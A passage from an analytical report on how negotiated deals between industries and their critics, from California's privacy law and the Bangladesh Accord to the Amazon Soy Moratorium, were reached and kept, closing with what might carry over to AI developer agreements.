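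Ross thought they were giving up too much. For example, the measure counted sharing data for commercial purposes as a sale, while the bill defined a sale more narrowly. The three had agreed in their bylaws to decide by majority vote. The two men outvoted her, and she signed the letter withdrawing the measure.

A 2014 law let sponsors withdraw a measure until officials certified it for the ballot, and in 2018 that deadline was 28 June. Legislators had to finish the text three days earlier because another law required a bill to be public for 72 hours before a final vote, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Negotiating and name-calling as California lawmakers head off ballot battles* (2018). Both houses passed the bill unanimously, and Governor Jerry Brown signed it less than two hours after it cleared the Assembly.

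The new law gave Californians the right to know what data a company held about them, to have it deleted and to stop its sale. Unlike the ballot measure, it could be changed by a simple majority, and in August more than 30 industry groups asked for immediate changes. "We had the hammer of the initiative," Ross said. "But now that hammer isn't there." Mactaggart later found that he had overlooked a clause on "service providers" that lobbyists had got into the bill. He thought it let Google and Facebook carry on much as before. He describes the mistake in Packet Storm's *The Fight Over the Fight for California's Privacy Future*, a repost of a Wired article.

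### Deadlines, alternatives and who could deliver

| | Hen housing, 2011 | Tobacco, 1997 | Privacy, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry's fallback | More ballot campaigns, which it expected to lose | Lawsuits and possible FDA regulation | An expensive campaign that it might lose |
| Advocates' fallback | Ballot measures, but not in every state | The same lawsuits, and an FDA power that the courts later rejected | A measure ready for the ballot |
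| What the other side had to guess | Whether the Humane Society would accept any cage | How much more the companies would concede | How much the companies would spend |
| Deadline | Signatures due the next day | None for Congress | Last day to withdraw the measure |
| Who had to approve the terms | Congress | Congress | California's legislature and governor |
| Result | Lapsed in 2014 | Died in the Senate in 1998 | Became law |

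Deadlines worked when missing them had an automatic consequence, as with the Washington signatures. UEP and the Humane Society also set a target of 30 June 2012 for the federal law, but the date passed without effect because Congress and the farm groups faced no consequence for missing it.

Each industry negotiated because the other side had a credible alternative, but industries can use the same tactic. In the week of the privacy deal, soft-drink companies had their own measure heading for the California ballot. It would have made it harder for local governments to pass any new tax, and the companies had spent more than $7 million on signatures. To keep the measure off the ballot, the legislature banned new local soda taxes for 12 years. Public health groups had no part in the talks and were stunned when the bill appeared.

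Paint manufacturers tried something similar with a measure to escape the cost of cleaning up lead paint. Legislators responded with a threat of their own. They introduced three bills to penalise the industry and offered to shelve them if the manufacturers withdrew the measure. The manufacturers withdrew it.

The three deals differed most in whether the people who made them could carry them out. Mactaggart's group had three members, a voting rule and the legal power to withdraw the measure. The legislature could pass its part of the deal the same week, so neither side had to trust the other for long. OpenAI's side probably also had the power to withdraw its own merged measure in 2026. In the tobacco talks, Myers couldn't commit the health movement to a deal, and nobody could commit Congress.

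The egg agreement fell in between. The Humane Society could stop its own campaigns, and did so years before it learned that Congress wouldn't act. UEP could sign, but the votes at each stage of the talks were about 20 to 10, and the board members in favour reportedly represented only 45% of the industry. UEP's lawyers had also told it not to share the details with ordinary members before signing, because of pending antitrust lawsuits. Small farmers who disliked the result formed a group to oppose the bill.

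### When an agency invites both sides to write the rule

Three well-known cases can't show how often negotiation works. American federal agencies provide a larger sample because some negotiate rules under a formal procedure that leaves records.

In *negotiated rulemaking*, a government agency drafts a rule with representatives of the people it will affect, such as companies, unions and environmental groups, instead of drafting it alone. The representatives and agency officials form a committee, usually with a neutral facilitator. The members work out which points matter most to them and trade concessions until they have a draft they can all accept, as Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking* describes. The agency then publishes the draft for comment before making it final, as it does with other rules. Congress endorsed the procedure in the Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990.

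If the committee can't agree, the agency writes the rule alone, so each member's fallback is the rule it expects from the agency, plus its chance of overturning that rule in court. As with the EU's code of practice for AI models, refusing to agree doesn't keep the old rules in place.

Coglianese (1997), in *Assessing Consensus*, found that negotiated rules took no less time than ordinary ones and attracted no fewer lawsuits. Supporters had expected both benefits, since people who help to write a rule should have less reason to challenge it. Opponents had gone to court over 6 of the 12 negotiated rules adopted by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), a higher rate than for the agency's rules overall. Coglianese suggested that formal negotiation can create new disputes, such as when a company complains that it had no seat on the committee or that the final rule departed from what the committee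 had agreed.

Twelve rules are a small sample, and lawsuits over 6 of them would not be very surprising if the true rate were anywhere between about 20% and 80%. The figures are good evidence that negotiation doesn't come close to eliminating lawsuits, but they don't show that negotiation causes them. The EPA also chose which rules to negotiate. If it chose the most contentious ones, they would have attracted more lawsuits anyway, but if it chose the easiest, negotiation was less effective at preventing lawsuits than the figures suggest.

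Philip Harter, whom FindLaw's *What Next for Negotiated Rulemaking?* describes as the main architect of the 1990 act, objected to how Coglianese measured the length of a rulemaking and to his treating very different lawsuits alike. A lawsuit that somebody files as a precaution and soon drops is much less serious than one that overturns a rule. With so few cases, such judgements matter a lot. If three of the six lawsuits had been trivial, the rate of serious challenges would have been 25% instead of 50%. Coglianese stood by his findings in a 2001 reply. Harter had promoted the procedure for years, so he had a stake in the answer, but his point about lawsuits is reasonable.

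Cornelius Kerwin and Laura Langbein studied EPA negotiations by asking the participants about them. The first phase of their study (Kerwin and Langbein, 1995) covered eight negotiations. Seven had ended successfully, and six of those had produced a proposed or final rule by then. The second phase added a comparison with conventional rules. Freeman and Langbein, who summarised both phases, concluded that negotiation was better than conventional rulemaking at producing information, helping the parties learn, building trust and making the rules acceptable to the people involved.

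These findings are compatible with Coglianese's. Committee members may learn a lot about one another and like the rule, even if someone outside the committee sues. When parties bargain with private information, what they learn may matter more than the number of lawsuits. But the participants' approval doesn't show that the rules protected the public better. People who weren't on the committees might have answered differently, and a small advocacy group may not be able to spare anyone for months of meetings.

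Agencies have seldom used negotiated rulemaking. Coglianese counted only a few dozen negotiated rules in thirteen years, when the federal government was issuing about 3,000 rules a year.

### The talks that nobody hears about

Official negotiations leave a record even when they fail. *The Role of Courts in Regulatory Negotiation* describes talks between four industries and four unions over workers' exposure to benzene, a toxic chemical. The talks ended without an agreement, but the participants found them worthwhile because each learned what the others needed.

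Failed private talks usually leave no public record. If UEP's directors had voted 10 to 20 instead of 20 to 10, both sides would have had good reason to keep quiet about the meeting with Pacelle. UEP wouldn't have wanted its members to know it had considered new cage rules, and the Humane Society wouldn't have wanted its supporters to know it had considered accepting cages.

Success rates can't be calculated from known cases because failed talks may never become public. Suppose 20 industries hold private talks with their critics. Five reach agreements and announce them. The other 15 fail, but only one of those failures becomes public. An outsider would see five agreements in six attempts, a success rate of 83%, when the true rate was 25%.

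The missing cases also make it harder to tell why talks succeed. A deadline preceded both the egg agreement and the privacy law, but if most of the unknown failures had deadlines too, deadlines may make little difference. The best available check is to compare all the negotiations that faced the same deadline, including those that failed. In June 2018, four sponsors of California ballot measures could have made a deal with the legislature. The privacy campaigners, the soft-drink industry and the paint companies withdrew their measures, while supporters of a rent-control measure reached no compromise and went to the voters. The rent-control supporters had the same deadline and right to withdraw as the others, so those conditions were not enough to produce a deal. Even this group of four leaves out anyone who threatened a measure and settled, or gave up, before collecting enough signatures.

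## Did those agreements hold, and did they raise standards?

Industry groups tried to change California's privacy law soon after it passed. Several older agreements between companies and their critics have run long enough for us to see whether the companies kept their promises. These agreements differ mainly in what a company risked by breaking them. Under one, trade unions could take a clothing brand to arbitration. Under others, campaigners could only criticise a company in public, or a trade association was supposed to make its own members comply.

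### A contract that unions can enforce

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed and killed at least 1,138 people. Three weeks later, two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with a group of clothing brands. The brands don't own the factories that make their clothes. Under the Accord, they have to get their suppliers to fix the hazards that inspectors find, and the unions can start arbitration against a brand that doesn't.

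By 30 September 2026 the programme covered 248 brands and 1,766 factories with 2.8 million workers, and inspectors had made 76,804 visits, according to International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*. The RMG Sustainability Council, which inspects the factories, counts 156,325 hazards up to June in its *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026). It had confirmed the repair of 81% of them. The factories claimed to have repaired 88%, so about 11,000 repairs were still waiting for inspection. Nearly four in ten hazards were found on follow-up visits, so a single round of audits would have missed them.

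Progress on some important hazards was slower. The council separately tracks certain fire, electrical and structural items with "high life-saving value", and for some of these it had confirmed only a little over half of the repairs. It began regular follow-up inspections of boilers in June 2025, and a year later it had confirmed 13% of boiler repairs, although factories claimed to have completed 73%. But factories couldn't keep running the worst boilers unrepaired. Of the 641 with critical defects, the council had verified repairs to 51%, and the other 49% were out of use, some permanently.

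In 2016 the unions used the arbitration clause to bring cases against two brands, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018). They accused the brands of letting suppliers leave hazards unrepaired and of not making sure that suppliers could afford the repairs. The tribunal ruled that it could hear the claims, but both brands settled before it decided whether they had broken the contract, and their names remain secret. One agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories, an average of at most about $13,000 each, and $300,000 to a fund for workers, according to IndustriALL.

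The settlements show that the clause had some force, but using it took time and legal help. The first case lasted two years from filing to closure, and the unions had free help from a large law firm, which IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* names as Covington & Burling. A small advocacy group without such help might never file a claim.

Even a binding contract lapses unless the parties renew it. The brands and unions agreed new versions in 2018, 2021 and 2023, in talks that IndustriALL calls "protracted and at times precarious". Factory owners also challenged the programme in court, and some brands left. In 2023 the parties made renewal easier by agreeing that the framework agreement would renew automatically after three years, without new negotiations, according to IndustriALL's *Brands commit to long-term future and expansion of International Accord* (2023). If talks fail,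 the existing terms continue, so a brand can't get weaker terms by stalling. The agreement for Bangladesh has no such protection. It expires on 31 December 2026, and in April the parties were still preparing to negotiate its renewal, according to International Accord's *13 Years after Rana Plaza*.

Brands can also leave when their term ends. Hugo Boss left the sister programme in Pakistan in January 2026. Campaigners then drew attention to blocked exits and poor fire protection at eight factories linked to the company, and in October it announced that it would return (Textalks' *Hugo Boss to rejoin Pakistan accord in January 2027* (2026)). So unions and campaigners still needed public pressure to keep a company under contract. The arrangement seems to be working on the whole, since a record 300 brands had joined by September 2026.

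### Did the factories become safer?

Repairs show effort, but they matter only if they prevent injuries. BIGD's *Ten Years After Rana Plaza* (2023) concludes that Bangladesh's garment factories have become much safer, though wages remain among the lowest in the world. But a before-and-after account can't separate the Bangladesh Accord's effect from the effects of other changes after the disaster, including changes to the country's labour law.

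The most careful evidence comes from a rival programme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, whose members were 29 clothing buyers such as Walmart and Target. Bangladeshi law required factories to have safety committees of workers and managers. In 2017 and 2018, Boudreau ran a trial in 84 of the buyers' suppliers, reported in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*. The Alliance enforced the law straight away in a randomly chosen half, with some training and six months of close monitoring, and left the other half for later.

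Within a few months, factories in the first group scored 0.16 standard deviations higher on an index of physical safety and awareness. This small gain would move a typical factory from the middle of the ranking to about the 56th percentile. In the 62 factories with records, the share of workers seeking care at factory clinics fell by 15–16%. Wages and employment did not suffer. By the final visit, the difference in safety was no longer statistically significant, and badly managed factories had not improved at all.

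The comparison factories supplied the same buyers, so the trial tested the effect of extra pressure to run a committee. It didn't test whether inspections and building repairs work, and Boudreau says deaths were too rare to study.

She also cites an earlier study by Amengual and Distelhorst that compared factories close to a cut-off in the clothing company Gap's audit grades. A failing grade improved compliance if it came with a threat to reduce orders. This is some of the best evidence that audits need penalties to improve compliance.

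Buyers can penalise suppliers without a union contract. The Alliance, a buyers' group, claimed in its final report to have got 93% of hazards repaired in about five years, according to Just Style. Each programme counted its own hazards, so we can't conclude that the Alliance did better. But buyers in both programmes could threaten a supplier's orders, which may have mattered more to a factory owner than the arbitration clause. The clause binds the buyers, who might otherwise lose interest.

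Safety work also costs money. Hossain, Iqbal and Chowdhury (2025), in *The Impact of Accord & Alliance Compliance Measures on RMG Firm Performance*, compared changes at 179 firms in the two programmes with changes at 143 firms outside them. Labour productivity rose in the programmes, but profits and access to markets did not measurably improve. The firms that joined may have differed from the others in ways that also affected these results. But if safety work brings no extra profit, owners may have little reason to do it unprompted.

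Two other studies found greater harm. *Anti-sweatshop activism and the safety-employment tradeoff* estimates that the reaction to the disaster left Bangladesh with 33.3% fewer garment factories by 2016, and 28.3% fewer garment jobs by 2017, than it would otherwise have had. It compares Bangladesh with a *synthetic control*, a weighted mix of other cases chosen to resemble Bangladesh before 2013. *The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers* uses a similar comparison built from other Bangladeshi industries. Women's garment wages rose at first, but by 2016 they were 20% below the level predicted from those industries, and women were 19 percentage points less likely to have a written contract.

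Both studies measure the combined effect of everything that followed Rana Plaza, so they don't show how much of the loss the Bangladesh Accord caused. They don't necessarily contradict Boudreau, who observed only factories that were still in business and selling to large buyers, so her data exclude workers whose factories closed or lost their foreign customers. The same programme could have made the surviving factories safer and left fewer people working in them.

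### Pledges that campaigners monitor

Congress never passed the egg bill that the Humane Society and the egg farmers had agreed on, but animal welfare groups later persuaded many of the companies that buy eggs to promise to stop using caged hens. Campaigners can only publicise a broken pledge, because the pledges are not contracts with them. The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of campaign groups, counts how many companies keep their pledges. Its 2025 report found that companies had fulfilled 92% of the pledges due by 2024, up from 89% a year earlier (Sarfas, *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*). The count covers 1,147 companies, according to Food Processing's *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled*, so about 90 had missed their deadlines. Some companies comply late, and fulfilment of the pledges due by 2023 later rose from 89% to 93% (*89% of cage-free egg commitments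 with deadlines of 2023*).

A reader of *As of July 2025, 92% of cage-free egg commitments* (2025) pointed out that the 92% is a share of companies, not of eggs. If the few companies that missed their deadlines bought half of the eggs covered by pledges, only the other half would be cage-free. The campaigners also do the counting themselves, and they have no comparison group of similar companies that made no pledge.

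The figures also don't show that campaigns caused the change. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* mentions laws as another explanation, since ten American states had restricted battery cages or the sale of eggs from caged hens, and the EU had banned battery cages from 2012. Companies selling eggs there may have had to switch anyway. Laws and campaigns probably also helped each other, as Lyon and Salant's model would predict.

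Whatever the cause, the cage-free share of American laying hens has risen from 10% to 48% in a decade, according to BriefGlance's *Cage-Free Divide* (2026). The Humane Society's endorsement of larger cages in 2011 didn't stop later campaigns for cage-free farming, though its critics had feared it might. But the failed bill would have covered every American laying hen, and about half still live in cages.

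Campaigners got a stronger promise from the companies that trade Brazilian soy. In 2006, after a Greenpeace campaign nearly led to a boycott, mainly by European buyers, the traders agreed to the Amazon Soy Moratorium (Rajão, Valdiones and colleagues, 2026, *End of the Soy Moratorium puts 13 million hectares in the Amazon*). A later version barred them from buying or financing soy from Amazon land deforested after July 2008. According to iNFOnews' *What Brazil's soy moratorium fight means*, monitors compared satellite images with government farm registries, traders had to block purchases from offending farms, and independent auditors checked the traders' supplier lists every year.

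The moratorium lasted almost twenty years, with good monitoring and no end date after 2016. Traders then came under legal and financial pressure to leave it. Brazilian law lets Amazon farmers clear up to 20% of their land, so the traders were refusing soy that farmers had grown legally. The soy farmers' lobby, Aprosoja, started an antitrust case in December 2024 (Mongabay, *Brazilian court restores Amazon soy moratorium for now*, 2025). Mato Grosso, the largest farming state, passed a law to withdraw tax breaks from companies that kept to the moratorium, and the Supreme Court allowed it (Reuters, *Brazil's Supreme Court deals blow to Amazon 'Soy Moratorium'*, 2025). At least three other states passed similar laws. On 5 January 2026 the traders' association, Abiove, announced that it was leaving (Brasil de Fato, *Brazil’s agribusiness giants quit Soy Moratorium, raising deforestation risks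 in the Amazon*, 2026).

In August the Supreme Court declared the moratorium constitutional, and the antitrust authority closed its case (MLex, *Brazil’s CADE closes Soy Moratorium cartel probe after Supreme Court ruling*, 2026). But the court also upheld the state laws. A lawyer for Greenpeace Brazil told Associated Press (2026) that this looked like a contradiction. A trader can now legally rejoin the moratorium but may lose its tax breaks for doing so. Rausch, Reis and colleagues report in *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium* that most traders had ended their commitments in early 2026.

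Rajão and colleagues estimate that the end of the moratorium puts 13 million hectares at risk, roughly the area of England. This is a forecast of what farmers could clear, not a measure of how much forest the moratorium saved. Measuring that would require comparing the land it covered with similar land outside the rule and accounting for Brazil's other forest policies. Abiove says the federal government treated the moratorium as a fundamental part of its conservation policy, which makes their effects hard to separate.

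### When an industry checks itself

American chemical companies began a programme called Responsible Care in 1989, five years after the Bhopal disaster in India badly damaged the industry's reputation. Members promised to follow codes on safety and pollution, and at first no outsider enforced them. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox found that members improved no faster than chemical companies outside the programme. They conclude in the abstract that self-regulation is "difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions" (King).

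Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, names three problems with such programmes. The dirtiest companies may be the keenest to join because they most need a better reputation (*adverse selection*). Members may relax their efforts after joining because outsiders can't see what they do (*moral hazard*). And a company can benefit from the industry's improved reputation while others pay for it (*free riding*).

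The industry as a whole became cleaner over this period. Lenox attributed this mainly to public pressure and more efficient production (The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002)). Without companies outside the programme for comparison, people could have credited Responsible Care with the improvement. But companies chose whether to join, so the comparison can't fully rule out that members would have done even worse without the programme.

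By 2002 the industry had replaced its codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme that outsiders verified. According to a federal report that King cites in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, his research with Lenox directly helped Responsible Care achieve its promise. This is evidence that published criticism can change a programme's rules, but not that the new rules reduced pollution. To test that, someone would have to repeat the comparison with companies outside the programme, using data from after the change.

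### Technology companies and their secrets

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) is the closest of these examples to AI. Internet companies, human rights groups, academics and investors founded it in 2008 to protect free expression and privacy. Outside assessors periodically review how member companies apply its principles, and members discuss problems with one another in confidence.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group and founding member of the Global Network Initiative (GNI), left in 2013, after leaks about surveillance by the National Security Agency. It left because the government had blocked companies from telling the other members how it interfered with the companies' security, not because EFF had caught a company breaking GNI's rules. In its resignation letter, quoted in Help Net Security's *EFF leaves the Global Network Initiative*, EFF pointed out that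 the confidential talks relied on companies being frank about the limits they faced. EFF no longer felt able to put its name to joint statements.

A second member left GNI over money and management. In *NYU Center for Business and Human Rights resigns its membership*, Labowitz and Posner (2016) wrote that GNI lacked the resources, staff and governance it needed, and that it was too early to admit telecommunications companies.

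These resignations show a weakness in assessments by invitation. An assessor who can see only what a company may legally disclose could honestly give a good report to a company with a serious problem. We can't tell from the resignations whether GNI made internet users safer, and there is no comparison group to test that.

### Forty initiatives

After a decade studying programmes in which companies and civil society set standards together, the nonprofit MSI Integrity concluded in 2020 that "this grand experiment has failed" (quoted in Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Rethinking MSIs*, 2020). Its report, *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020), examined 40 of these "multi-stakeholder initiatives", including their standards, monitoring, complaints procedures and evidence of results. The initiatives could help companies and critics learn and build trust, but in MSI Integrity's view nobody should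 rely on them to protect human rights.

A reply published by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre defended four initiatives. Its author admitted that all four had "fallen well short of perfect consistency" but thought they strengthened accountability and filled gaps governments had left. He wanted them to become more transparent and accountable and to take the criticism seriously.

The two sides disagree partly about what to compare the initiatives with. MSI Integrity measured them against the protection people ought to have, and most programmes would fail that test. The reply compared them with what governments were actually providing, which was sometimes nothing. The review had no matched group of industries without an initiative, so it can't show whether workers and communities would have been better or worse off without them. MSI Integrity also feared that initiatives were taking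 the place of laws. If so, the right comparison is with the laws that might have passed, which nobody can observe.

### Which features went with compliance?

| | What a company risked | Who checked | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh Accord | Arbitration for brands, lost orders for factories | Independent engineers | 81% of hazards repaired; still running |
| Cage-free pledges | Public criticism | Campaigners | 92% of due pledges kept, by their count |
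| Soy Moratorium | Lost sales and a boycott | Satellites and auditors | Held for almost 20 years; most traders left in 2026 |
| Responsible Care, early years | Very little | The industry | Members did no better than other companies |
| Global Network Initiative | Criticism and lost partners | Outside assessors | Two prominent members resigned; effect unknown |

Five cases are too few to separate the effects of sanctions, inspections and publicity, especially as the Bangladesh Accord has all three, but some contrasts are still useful. The soy traders had excellent monitoring and left anyway once staying became expensive, so inspection alone doesn't hold an agreement together. The egg buyers faced no legal penalty and mostly kept their promises. A company either buys cage-free eggs or it doesn't, and the campaigners who had won the pledges kept publishing the results and could start a new campaign.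 According to Tuck School of Business, King says effective programmes share pressure from campaigners or a threat of regulation, impartial checks (often by third parties), and a forum for revising the rules. The Gap study and Boudreau's trial are stronger evidence than these comparisons because each varied the pressure on otherwise similar factories.

### What would carry over to AI?

Independent inspection should carry over fairly well to promises about a company's procedures, such as running the tests in its safety framework. But a model's dangerous abilities are much harder to inspect than a factory's blocked exits, which anyone walking through the building can see.

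Accident statistics will be less help. Suppose each of five developers has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. The chance of ten years without one is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. If an agreement halves the risk, the chance rises to about 78%. We could learn little from ten years without a catastrophe about whether the agreement had worked. Regulators will have to judge by more frequent events, such as failed tests, late repairs and near misses like the break-in at Hugging Face. This makes incident reporting more important for AI than it was for factories, which had enough injuries to count.

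A penalty deters a company that cares only about money if the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught exceeds what the company would save by breaking its promise. If skipping a test saves a developer $5 million, SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million won't deter it even if detection is certain. A suspension that would cost $100 million could deter it with a detection rate of just over 5%. Penalties need to be heavier when detection is poor, but heavier penalties also give a company more reason to hide what it finds.

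In Bangladesh, a few hundred brands could pressure the factories because the factories depended on their orders. AI developers sell to millions of customers, few of whom could hurt a developer by leaving. Governments and large companies might be exceptions, since they can write audit requirements into their contracts. The FRONTIER Act would leave states free to set rules for their own purchases. Advocates could also ask for a contract that lets them start arbitration themselves, as the garment unions' contract does. The White House Accord gives them no such right, and only the attorney general can enforce the frontier laws in California and Illinois. A developer has little reason to sign such a contract unless advocates can offer something in return, such as withdrawing a ballot measure.

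The threat behind an AI agreement would also have to last, and governments can change it, as well as the developers' opponents. Brazilian states made it expensive for soy traders to keep a promise that went beyond the law, and President Trump has already rebuked Anthropic's chief executive for pledging to slow down. The Brazilian case also shows a legal risk for the pacing pact that three state legislators proposed to AI companies. Like the soy moratorium, the pact would be an agreement among competitors to hold back, so an antitrust authority might treat it as a cartel. Congress could exempt the pact, but the pact would then depend on Congress, as the egg and tobacco deals did.
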